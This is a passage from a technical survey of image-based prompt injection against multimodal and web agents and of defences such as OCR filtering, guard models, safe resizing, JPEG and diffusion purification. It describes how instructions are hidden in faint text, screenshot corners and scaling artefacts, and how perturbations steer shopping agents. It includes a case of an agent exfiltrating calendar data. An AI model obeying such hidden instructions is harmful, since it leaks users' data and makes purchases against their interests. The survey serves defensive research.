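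The last three defences use optical character recognition (OCR), the machine reading of text. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, transcribes the document, and the agent gets both the transcript and the original image. GPT-5-mini leaves out anything it identifies as an injection, but the agent can still read it in the image, so filtering the transcript does little by itself. Adding a warning against instructions that appear only in the image helps, though much less on GPT-5.5 than on the other two models.

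The sandwich version lets through the fewest attacks on average, 11%. It keeps the injection in the transcript and puts a warning before and after the whole text, saying that the text is untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions inside it. This probably works better than a general warning because it marks the attacker's exact words as data, so the model doesn't have to work out which words in the picture the warning covers, though the study doesn't test this explanation. The sandwich still lets through 5% to 21% of attacks because the model may not follow the warning and the picture still contains the injection outside the marked passage.

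The researchers tuned every image against the unprotected model and adapted none of the attacks to the defences. An attacker who knew about the sandwich could search for wording that survives it. Given what Nasr and colleagues found with text defences, the rates in the table are best read as minimums. The study also doesn't report how the defences affect accuracy on clean images, including how many ordinary questions the agent would get wrong after the resolution was halved.

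### Words that people miss and models read

Removing the words from the picture itself would be a stronger defence, but the filter would first have to find every word the agent can read, and OCR software often can't.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports on the security company DeepKeep's tests of an attack it calls InkJect. DeepKeep hid instructions in an image in a public code repository, for example as white text on a white background. It also found that skewing the text defeated OCR scanners while the models could still read it. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep named two OpenAI and two Anthropic models as susceptible, but the report gives no success rates.

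Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, measured how faint text can be and still be read by a model. In their tests, an agent controls an Android phone using screenshots, and a malicious app draws a nearly transparent layer containing the text over the whole screen. The researchers put the limit of human detection at about 5% opacity and tested text at opacities from 2% to 20%. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every opacity.

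Black text at opacity α changes a white pixel's value from 255 to 255 × (1 − α). At 2% opacity, the value rounds to 250, a change of 5 levels. Such text would fit within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, even though it consists of ordinary letters. An attacker can use a change this small without needing gradients.

However, this test used a harmless phrase and measured reading rather than obedience. *Repeat-After-Me* measured obedience while fading the injected line towards the colour of the page. At the lowest contrast, the success rate fell from 47% to zero on both Claude and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. Faint text is a serious threat to some models and perhaps a minor one to others, at least with injections of this kind. Zhang, Xie and colleagues got one agent to obey a hidden overlay that told it to pause before its next screenshot. The pause gave the malicious app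 time to alter the saved screenshot, and the agent then typed text that ran as a command on the PC controlling the phone.

A screenshot can also contain pixels that the screen never shows, because phone displays have rounded corners but screenshots are rectangular. On a Google Pixel 4, the hidden strip is about 78 pixels wide at a depth of 12 pixels, which is enough for a short command. All five agents in the study read text placed there. A filter can blank out the corners without removing anything the user could see.

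An attacker can also use colour to hide content. People notice differences in brightness more readily than differences in hue, so the researchers drew an icon on a white image by changing only the hue, and the models recognised it. A filter that converts the image to greyscale before checking it would erase the icon and so miss it.

For faint text, they recommend increasing the contrast of screenshots, which they describe as partial protection. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique in its detector for web agents. The detector inverts every pixel brighter than 240, then runs OCR on both the original and the altered image. On a white page, text with a brightness of 239 stays at 239 while the background drops from 255 to 0, so letters that were almost invisible become bright on black. Without this step, the detector caught 57% of attacks instead of 66%. But inversion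 doesn't increase the contrast of the faintest text. At 2% opacity, the letters go from 250 to 5 and the page from 255 to 0, so the difference is still 5 levels.

Some text becomes visible only when the system shrinks the image, as Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes, so the filter should examine the same pixels that the model will receive.

### What makes a rendering succeed

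Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, looked for a general measure of how well a model will read words in an image. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white at twelve font sizes, and also rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded the 20-pixel versions. They prompted the model to follow the instructions in the image. These were therefore jailbreaks with no competing task, so the success rates are weak evidence about injection, but the comparison between renderings is still useful.

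As the letters grew from 6 to 10 pixels, the success rate rose from 1% to 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 15% to 74% on Mistral Large 3. It levelled off at larger sizes. Halving the contrast made little difference, but heavy blur cut the rate from 18% to 0.7% on Claude and from 75% to 27% on Mistral.

These results track a quantity called embedding distance. An embedding model converts pictures and passages of text into vectors, placing items with similar content close together. If u is the vector for the rendered image and v the vector for the same words as text, the distance is

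d = ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖,

where dividing by the length of each vector leaves only its direction. A small d means that the embedding model treats the picture much like the text. Across the font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success was between −0.71 and −0.93 for two embedding models and four target models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Each of those correlations is based on only twelve points, one average per font size. They help a tester choose what to try by showing which renderings models read best, but they can't separate hostile images from harmless ones, because a clearly printed memo is also close to its own text.

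In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) selected 50 requests that had worked on GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed as degraded images. They perturbed the images by up to 32/255 to reduce the distance between each image and its text, without using the target models. On heavily blurred images, success on Claude rose from zero to 28%. An attacker can therefore combine the two kinds of attack, using a perturbation to help the model read words that look too blurred to matter.

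A model that can read a request may still refuse it. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o couldn't read the request in 35 cases before the perturbation and 10 after it, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. On some images, Mistral complied less often after the perturbation. The researchers chose the 50 requests because they seemed promising, so the rates would probably be lower on a random sample. They also didn't test whether detectors notice the altered images.

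### Guard models for screenshots

Transcribing a screenshot and passing the words to an existing text detector works badly. Du, Fang and colleagues tried this on eight sets of attacks against web agents. On average, DataSentinel caught 2% of the attacks, PromptGuard 7% and PromptArmor, the best, 29%. Some of the attacks change pixels and contain no text. Malicious pop-ups do contain text, but the detectors caught at most 8% of them, probably because an invitation to click looks like ordinary web text.

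SnapGuard, their own detector, searches the transcript for phrases that prompt an action, such as requests for a password or invitations to follow a link. It also measures how varied the picture is. If g is the change in brightness at a pixel compared with its neighbours, the score is the variance of g over the whole screenshot:

φ = E[g²] − (E[g])².

SnapGuard treats any page that scores below 4,450 as suspicious. Ordinary pages mix text, photographs and blank areas, and two examples scored about 17,000. Two attack pages scored 457 and 2,672.

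SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average, compared with 55% for GPT-4o prompted to look for injections, and took 1.8 seconds per image against GPT-4o's 14.5. But SnapGuard also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged none. GPT-4o did as well or better on all five sets of attacks that rely on written or page content, catching 80% to 93% of them. SnapGuard's higher average comes from the three sets of pixel attacks, and on one of those it flagged 13% of the malicious screenshots, no higher than its rate for harmless ones. Its visual check is also easy to evade, as the web-agent tests described earlier showed.

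*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard specifically for web pages. The guard receives the user's task, the screenshot and the page's text, and runs while the agent decides what to do. If it detects an injection, it holds the agent's next action until the user approves. GPT-5 generated the training pages, on 164 topics and in 230 visual styles, and the researchers inserted instructions at random positions in some of them. The guard learned first from worked examples of reasoning, then by trial and error with a reward for correct verdicts.

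The larger version of WebAgentGuard, with 8 billion parameters, detected 98.4% of injections on new pages of the same type, with no false alarms. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older guard built mainly to detect jailbreaks, detected 1.4%. On other researchers' attacks, WebAgentGuard detected 87.6% to 93.7%. In full runs with a browser agent based on Gemini 2.0 Pro, it cut the attack success rate from at least 84% to zero. It takes 3.2 seconds per step, less than the agents need, so it causes no delay unless it raises an alarm.

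False alarms are more common on real websites. In a test with pop-ups added to popular sites, 91.3% of the guard's alarms were correct, but about half of the pages were malicious. The published figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the harmless pages. If errors were independent, a harmless task with 20 screenshots would trigger at least one alarm 81% of the time. At SnapGuard's false-alarm rate of 14%, that would rise to 95%. Chen and colleagues recovered some of the lost task completions by letting the user approve a flagged page once. GPT-4.1, with no special training, caught 80% of the attacks in the same test and raised no false alarms, so an operator who can't tolerate interruptions might prefer it.

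A guard that reads pages can also be a target of injection. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that told the guard to report the page as safe. Detection improved in most cases, apparently because the sentence was itself a clear sign of an attack. But they tried only one fixed sentence, and its failure doesn't show how the guard would withstand a search like the one in *Repeat-After-Me*, which went through as many as 1,600 versions. The guard's ordinary mistakes suggest a possible weak point, since in two examples it noticed the injection at the start of its reasoning, then lost track of it and declared the page safe.

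### When the words are what the agent came for

Agents with cameras can't rely on a page's code or a list of trusted websites. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) printed instructions on objects such as signs and placed the objects where a model was likely to look. The attacker didn't know what the user would ask and couldn't query the system. Across ten models, the attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulated environments. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, they succeeded more than 80% of the time despite motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text angle.

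*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, proposes a filter for such scenes called TaCo-Guard. OCR finds each piece of text, a language model scores how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and the filter blurs the pieces with high scores. Blurring too much may remove useful information, according to the paper.

Screening the words in an image can do little harm when the model doesn't need them, as when it is asked what object a photograph shows. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) looks for text that is likely to affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. The final answer depends on whether the model responds consistently to both copies. On images with misleading labels, QuISE has a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% (roughly the share of fooled answers it corrects) and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% (roughly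 the share of correct answers it spoils).

If a user asks for the total on a receipt, the text most likely to affect the answer is the total itself, and replacing it with irrelevant words would destroy the only evidence. QuISE's low harm rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for receipts. Blurring is risky too, because a model may misread a smudged 8 as a 3 and report the wrong amount with no sign of an error. A solid box at least makes it obvious that something is missing.

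Forms contain legitimate instructions, such as "sign here" and "return this page by 31 March", that an agent needs when helping someone complete the form. A filter that removes every instruction would make the form useless, but one that removes only suspicious instructions could miss a politely worded request to send the form to a false address.

Road signs exist to give instructions, so a delivery robot can't safely ignore every instruction it sees. If it ignores a real sign that says "Road closed, turn left", it may drive into a trench. But if it obeys every sign, an attacker can redirect it by putting up a fake one. Even when OCR reads both signs perfectly, the text can't show which is real if the words are identical.

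## Re-encoding the image: resizing, compression, blur and noise

A filter that screens words can't detect an adversarial perturbation, because the perturbation contains no text. Re-encoding slightly alters the whole image, by resizing, compressing or otherwise degrading it, in the hope of disrupting a precisely computed attack more than the content. This doesn't require finding the hostile part, and it takes little computing and no second model. But most agents already resize their images, and careless resizing lets an attacker swap one picture for another.

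### Pictures that change when they shrink

When an application shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width and height, each pixel of the small version stands for a 4×4 block of the original. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. An attacker who knows which pixel it copies can put a second picture in those positions and leave almost 94% of the photograph's pixels unchanged. A person viewing the full-size image sees the photograph with some faint speckling, while the model receives only the second picture.

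Xiao and colleagues introduced this attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). It fooled image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun, even though those services hid the details of their resizing. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, then explained why so many resizing methods are vulnerable. All of them move a small window across the original and compute each new pixel as a weighted average of the pixels inside the window. The window moves in steps of β, the ratio of the old size to the new. If the window is σ pixels wide, the share r of the original's pixels that can affect the result has an upper limit:

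r ≤ (σ_h × σ_v) / (β_h × β_v),

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. Nearest neighbour has σ = 1, so shrinking fourfold in each direction gives 1/16. An attacker can lower this share by supplying a larger image, because β grows while σ often stays the same. A 1920×1080 screenshot that shrinks to 1456×819 offers much less room. Here β is only 1.3, so even nearest neighbour uses more than half of the pixels, and a hidden picture would be obvious at full size.

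Blending more pixels into each new one doesn't solve the problem if some count for much more than others. Bicubic resizing blends 16, with unequal weights. Trail of Bits brightened the most heavily weighted pixels in a dark part of an image so that when software shrank the image, the area turned red and black letters stood out, spelling an instruction. In one demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The model followed the instruction and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. With Zapier's default configuration, every tool call ran without the user's approval. The attack also worked on Google Assistant, the agent Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, which displays the full-size image, so the user can't see what the model received.

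Training a model to resist perturbations wouldn't help. Quiring and colleagues point out that the shrunk image can be a perfect picture of whatever the attacker chose, so the model recognises it correctly. Human review of the original doesn't help either. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that the trick also works in reverse, so that people see forbidden content in an image that looks harmless to an automated check after shrinking.

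### A rule for resizing

Quiring and colleagues derive two conditions for shrinking an image safely. The window of source pixels used for each output pixel must be at least as wide as the step between windows, so that no pixels are skipped, and every pixel in the window must count equally. Area scaling, which averages each block, meets both conditions. Suppose every pixel in a 4×4 block has the value 200 and an attacker turns one black. Nearest neighbour gives 0 if it happens to copy that pixel, while area scaling gives (15 × 200 + 0)/16 = 187.5.

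The name of a method doesn't reveal whether it is safe, because software libraries implement the same method differently. These are the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the versions they inspected:

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Area | β | β | β |

In Pillow, the bilinear and bicubic windows widen as the image shrinks more, so every pixel still contributes to the result. Quiring and colleagues tried to alter 600 photographs so that each would shrink into a different picture, then showed some of the results to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the attacks once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed the second picture in the full-size image, because the attacker had to change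 so many pixels. But the image still shrank into the intended picture. Pillow's protection therefore depends on someone looking at the full-size image, which nobody does when an agent runs unattended.

Area scaling also leaves traces of hidden content, because it averages the pixels in each block. Blackening one pixel in a white block of 16 lowers the average by 255/16, or about 16 levels. That is too little to replace one picture with another, but the models in the phone study described earlier could read text only 5 levels darker than a white page. Area scaling therefore removes a hidden picture but may leave faint words, which the word filter would have to catch.

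Quiring and colleagues built a stronger filter that replaces each pixel the resizer would use with the median of the 2β by 2β window around it, leaving out any other pixels the resizer would use. An attacker would have to change about half of the pixels in a window to control its median, and attackers who knew about the filter could not do this without leaving obvious marks. The filter suits photographs, because neighbouring pixels in them are usually similar, but it could ruin a document. With β = 4, the window covers 8×8 pixels. A letter stroke two pixels wide fills about a quarter of it, so the median is the colour of the page and the stroke disappears. Area scaling would turn the same stroke grey, which a model may still be able to read.

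A detector is another option. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replace the whole shrunk image, even when the attacker knew about the detector. Their methods also did well when the attacker changed only a small part of the image.

Whatever resampling method it uses, the application should shrink the image first, run every check on the result, and send exactly those pixels to the model. The shrunken image should be small enough that the model's provider has no reason to resize it again. Trail of Bits prefers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and recommends showing users a preview of what the model receives. It also warns against relying on whichever algorithm seems least vulnerable, since attackers can study that one too.

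Two newer attacks support this advice. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) adjusts a hidden instruction according to the model's responses. It worked 84.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while fixed versions averaged 32.1%. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents images in which models find no instruction at 512×512 pixels but can read one after drastic shrinking. These succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four commercial models. If the words emerge because shrinking averages away fine detail, area scaling would reveal them too, but a check on the shrunk copy could still detect them.

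In Zhao and colleagues' study, the attack's average success rate fell from 17.7% when the image was shrunk to 128×128 pixels to 5.6% at 336×336. An agent that works from screenshots more than 1,000 pixels wide is at little risk from this attack unless it also makes thumbnails.

### Two attacks on shopping agents

Defenders have a rule for resizing because its public formula shows which pixels matter. A perturbation exploits a model's millions of learned weights, and nobody has a comparable list of pixels to protect. Two attacks from 2026 show how much harm a perturbation can do to an agent even when the attacker controls only one picture on a page.

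PRAC, which appeared in April 2026, is an attack that a dishonest seller could use. A user asks the agent for a product such as a T-shirt, and the agent sees a page with five suitable options. The seller can alter only the photograph of one product, by at most 8/255 per pixel value. The perturbation shifts the model's attention weights towards that photograph, raising its average share of the attention on the final screenshot from about 6% to 21%.

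With unaltered photographs, the agents chose the seller's product 20.8% of the time, about as often as by chance. With PRAC, they chose it 82.3% of the time on average across four open models and three styles of prompt. Printing "Choose this product" on the photograph raised the rate to only 35.7%. In *Repeat-After-Me*, by contrast, words worked far better than perturbations, but PRAC used the models' weights and only had to influence a choice between five products. The user had also asked the agent to buy a T-shirt, so a monitor that looks for harmful actions has no reason to flag the purchase.

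*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, an attack designed to control which item a web agent clicks. Many web agents label the items on a page, ask the model for a label, and have ordinary code click the matching item. The same product may be item A on one visit and item C on the next. Earlier attacks aimed for a fixed answer, which could point to a product the attacker didn't intend after the page changed. WebMirage prepares its image for many arrangements of the page and focuses on the few words of the model's answer that the agent's code turns into a click.

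Han and colleagues tested 2,250 tasks, most of them on 13 public shopping and booking sites. The browser clicked the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best of three earlier attacks. In full runs with one of the agents, 86.9% of tasks ended with the purchase or booking the attacker wanted. The image rarely had an effect when it was irrelevant to the request, which would make it harder to notice. When the page was arranged in a way the attacker hadn't prepared for, success fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

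Several choices in the study favour the attacker. Han and colleagues had the agent's code and the model's weights while they prepared each image, and they used a perturbation budget of 16/255. Halving that budget to 8/255 cut success on retail tasks from 93.8% to 73.2%. They tested older open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. They also adapted the earlier attacks to a task they weren't designed for, so the 17.4% figure may understate how well those attacks can work. To avoid harming real shoppers, the team swapped the image inside their own browser, whereas a real shop might resize and compress a seller's upload before an agent saw it.

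### Do perturbations carry over to closed models?

Preparing either attack requires the model's weights, and the companies behind the leading commercial models keep those secret. An attacker would have to prepare the image on open models and hope that it works on a closed one.

Attack images usually transfer between closely related models. PRAC images made for Qwen3-VL worked 93% and 96% of the time on two models other developers had derived from it, though only 62% on a third. WebMirage images worked 81% to 94% of the time on newer versions or variants of the model the attacker had used. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its agent should therefore assume that attackers have the weights, even if it never publishes its own version.

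Attacks transfer much less well between unrelated models. WebMirage succeeded only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time across model families, and all of its targets were open models. PRAC created images that worked on three open models at once, which researchers generally expect to help with transfer, and tested them on two small commercial models. With one style of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's product 25.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the unaltered photograph. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 17.9% of the time, down from 20.9%. Neither result differs much from chance.

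*Repeat-After-Me* explained such transfer failures by the enormous number of possible replies, of which the attacker needs exactly one. PRAC needs one of only five outcomes and still doesn't transfer, so the number of possible replies can't fully explain the failures. Differences in how each model turns pixels into vectors probably matter too.

Some evidence points the other way. One perturbation in *Repeat-After-Me* occasionally worked on a commercial Gemini model, and Balakrishnan and Mendapara's perturbations carried over to Claude, though their images also contained words. Han and colleagues found that WebMirage made the attacker's command more likely on every unrelated model, even when the agent did something else. In one case, the typical probability of each token in the command rose from about 28% to 48%, but the attack succeeded only 15% of the time. Such an increase could still matter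 when the agent is nearly undecided between two products.

On balance, words in an image are still a greater threat to closed models than perturbations crafted on other models, though the evidence covers only a few attacks, and PRAC's commercial targets were among the smallest available. Attackers can craft perturbations directly on an open-weight model, so an agent built on one depends much more on re-encoding for protection.

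### What JPEG does to a small change

JPEG compression separates an image into one channel for brightness and two for colour, and divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It then describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from an even tone to fine checks. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. To save space, the encoder divides each coefficient c by a quantisation step q and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder later multiplies by q again:

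c′ = q × round(c / q).

With a quantization step of 16, a coefficient of 48 is stored as 48/16 = 3 and decoded as 48. If a perturbation adds 5, then 53/16 is about 3.3, which rounds to 3, so the decoder still returns 48 and the perturbation is removed. If it adds 9, then 57/16 is about 3.6, which rounds to 4, so the decoder returns 64 and the change grows from 9 to 16.

The starting value matters too. A coefficient of 55 comes back as 48, but adding just 2 turns it into 64. In general, if the coefficients are spread evenly between multiples of q, a change δ smaller than q crosses a rounding boundary in a fraction δ/q of cases. Each crossing produces a change of q, so the average change is

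(δ/q) × q = δ,

exactly what it was before compression.

JPEG nevertheless removes many perturbations because coefficients aren't spread evenly. In most photographs, the coefficients for fine patterns are close to zero, in the middle of a rounding interval, so small changes to them disappear. The changes that survive are larger than the attacker intended and no longer work together as planned. But rounding can also erase faint writing. If a pale letter stroke adds 5 to a coefficient of 48, rounding removes the stroke just as it removed the perturbation.

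An attacker who expects JPEG compression can build the perturbation from broad patterns, which are much more likely to survive. Raising all 64 pixels of a block by 8 levels, which a budget of 8/255 allows, changes the coefficient for the block's average brightness by 64, or four rounding steps of 16. JPEG also typically uses smaller steps for broad patterns than for fine ones, because people notice errors in broad patterns more easily. The rounding would normally leave the attacker without a useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, much as in BPDA.

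PRAC's designers tested both situations at JPEG quality 75 out of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent, prompted to reason before acting, chose the attacker's product.

| Model | Unaltered photograph | PRAC | PRAC, then JPEG | PRAC prepared for JPEG, then JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20% | 94% | 22% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22% | 78% | 22% | 32% |
| Kimi-VL | 20% | 97% | 19% | 34% |
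| EvoCUA | 22% | 68% | 28% | 45% |

JPEG compression looks like a nearly complete defence against the original attack images, cutting average success from 84% to 23%. When the attacker prepares for JPEG, the average rises to 41%. That is still less than half the success rate without compression, and about 20 points of it are sales the seller would have made by chance. PRAC's designers conclude that JPEG isn't a reliable defence, which is right for an operator who needs a guarantee. Still, JPEG is an easy way to make the attack less profitable, and it worked better than one might expect, though a more thorough attack might recover more of the loss.

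### Blur, noise and fewer brightness levels

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so its effect depends on the shape of the perturbation. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves about 1% of the contrast in a pattern of alternating light and dark pixel columns, about 40% in a line one pixel wide, and almost all of it in a broad patch. An attacker can therefore evade blurring by using broad patches, much as with JPEG. A stronger blur can counter this, but it soon makes small letters unreadable because they are made of thin lines.

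Adding random noise doesn't remove a perturbation at all. The hope is to drown it out, and a rough calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose 10,000 pixels influence a decision equally and the attacker shifts each by 16 levels in the most harmful direction. The total push is 160,000 units. Now add random noise of up to 16 levels in either direction. Most of it cancels out, and what remains is typically

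√10,000 × 16/√3 ≈ 924 units,

less than 1% of the attacker's push. Real models don't simply add up pixels, so noise can have other effects, but it may have to disturb the model's view of the whole picture before it disturbs the attack. Taking a vote over many noisy copies is a different method, with its own mathematics.

Reducing the bit depth keeps fewer brightness levels and has the same threshold effect as JPEG, applied directly to pixel values. With 4 bits per colour instead of 8, only 16 levels remain, spaced 17 apart. Black text at 2% opacity on a white page has the value 250, which rounds to 255, so the text disappears. At 4% opacity, the value is 245, which rounds down to 238, so the text becomes easier to see. In a photograph whose pixel values are spread across the range, a perturbation of 8 levels crosses a boundary in about 47% of cases (8/17) and becomes a change of 17. Bit-depth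 reduction is most useful on plain backgrounds, and only against the faintest marks.

Han and colleagues applied several such changes to the product images on their test pages, including the attacker's image. They don't report adapting WebMirage to any of these filters.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 100% | 82.5% |
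| Noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Clean accuracy without a filter is 100% because the study included only tasks that the agent completed correctly when there was no attack. A second attempt at such a task can only do as well or worse, so some of the drop in clean accuracy that filters appear to cause may be ordinary variation between runs.

The blur doesn't lower accuracy in this test, but it stops few attacks. JPEG and the weaker noise each lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and JPEG stops more attacks. The stronger noise halves the attack's success, but it also makes the agent fail two in five of the tasks it could do before. None of these filters would make the agents safe to use on pages that contain WebMirage images, even if the attack isn't adapted to the filter.

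JPEG at the same quality setting reduced PRAC to roughly the level of chance, but WebMirage still succeeded three times in four. One likely reason is WebMirage's larger budget, since a change of 16 levels is more likely than one of 8 to cross a rounding boundary. The attacks also differ in what they optimise, and their main tests have no model in common, so we can't tell from the published results how much each difference matters. A JPEG result for one attack is therefore weak evidence of how JPEG will affect another.

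Applying the filters only to product images also reduced how much they hurt performance when there was no attack, because the names and prices on the page stayed sharp. A filter that receives a finished screenshot can't easily treat the images separately, so it degrades the text along with the photographs. An agent that controls its own browser can re-encode each picture before the page is drawn. This would work better for shopping pages, although any small print inside the photographs would still be degraded.

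### Scrambling the labels instead

WebMirage works by making the model produce a particular label, so Han and colleagues also tried a defence that changes the labels instead of the pixels. At every step, it gives each item a new random six-character label, such as D7F3C9, instead of a simple A or B, so an attacker can't prepare an image in advance that targets the right label. On retail tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%.

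However, clean accuracy fell from 100% to 15.9%. The best of the five models completed 29.4% of the harmless tasks and the worst 5.3%. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from agents that could no longer choose the right item either. Newer models might cope better with random labels, and Han and colleagues suggest training models to use them, but they leave open whether the protection would last. It might not, because PRAC draws attention to the photograph itself rather than aiming for a label, so an attacker who combined the two approaches might not need to know the label in advance.

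## Purifying the image with a generative model

Unlike JPEG compression, blur and noise, purification uses a generative model of what pictures look like. The model rebuilds each input as a plausible picture, ideally without the perturbation. In the AVERT comparison described earlier, a purifier called DiffPure stopped every attack but greatly reduced performance on clean images. The attackers didn't know it was in use.

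### Adding noise and removing it again

Most purifiers use a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Developers train it by adding random noise to ordinary pictures and having it predict the noise. To generate a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, starts from the suspect picture instead. It first mixes the picture x with random noise z:

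x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the result goes to the classifier or agent.

For small photographs, Nie and colleagues used a noise level of 0.1. On the usual schedule, this lowers the picture's contrast by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, which is enough to mask a perturbation with a budget of 8/255.

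Noise alone wouldn't be enough, as the previous section explained, so a diffusion model then denoises the image. Where the noise has hidden fine detail, the model fills in detail typical of its training pictures.

Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become statistically more alike as the noise increases. They also derived a limit on how far the purified picture can be from the clean original. With high probability,

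distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where δ is the perturbation, γ grows with the noise level, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the noise level. The last two terms represent damage from the purification itself. A higher noise level hides the attack better but also lets the result drift further from the original. In a photograph of a lawn, a few invented blades of grass do no harm. On a receipt, an invented digit could change the total.

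DiffPure is attractive mainly because it works with an existing model and needs no examples of attacks. Adversarial training tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training. In one comparison, a classifier trained on pixel perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy against them but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the picture. With DiffPure, the figures were 70.0% and 55.0%. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and couldn't correct changes to an image's colours.

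### How DiffPure fared against better attacks

Most tests of DiffPure use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same type that used no extra data.

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient through every denoising step, and computing it directly can take more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues estimated it by solving a second equation, which introduces numerical errors. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the gradient by using fewer, larger steps to remove the same amount of noise, so the computation fits in memory. Under the same attack program, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% with the original gradient estimate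 and 46.8% with the new one. Another purifier, GDMP, had a robust accuracy of 75.6% against BPDA but 24.1% when the attack used the new gradients.

Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that *ADBM* (2024) also called the earlier tests insufficient and put DiffPure at 45.8%. In *FlowPure* (2025), Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues then used DiffHammer, an attack that searches for the random purification paths easiest to exploit. They purified each attack image ten times. The newest test, by Du and colleagues, uses the exact gradients described earlier.

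| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.8% |
| DiffHammer, average of ten runs | 40.6% |
| DiffHammer, correct in all ten runs | 17.7% |
| Exact gradients, average over 50 runs, 2026 | 42.8% |

The 17.7% figure matters if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. It should be compared with 73.7%, the share of images that all ten runs classified correctly without an attack, rather than with DiffPure's clean accuracy of 90%. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 89.1%, almost as high as without an attack, while the unprotected classifier's was 0.04%. More than half of DiffPure's apparent strength therefore depends on keeping the purifier secret, and the earlier results on transfer between filters suggest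 that secrecy may not protect much.

On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in many more categories, attacks using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from the original 40.9% to 22% with the same type of classifier. Du and colleagues tested only 100 of these images, so the 22% figure is uncertain, but the drop is large.

### Why purification works at all

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from the clean originals, although the natural explanation of how it works is that it brings them closer. The distance from the originals rose from about 1.1 before purification to 3.6 after it, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

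They then fixed the purifier's random draws and purified many slightly different versions of the same picture. The versions started within a radius of about 1.0 and ended within 0.24. The purifier moves both the clean and attacked versions farther from the original, but to nearly the same place, so the attacker's change shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Purifiers that shrank these differences more also had greater genuine robustness.

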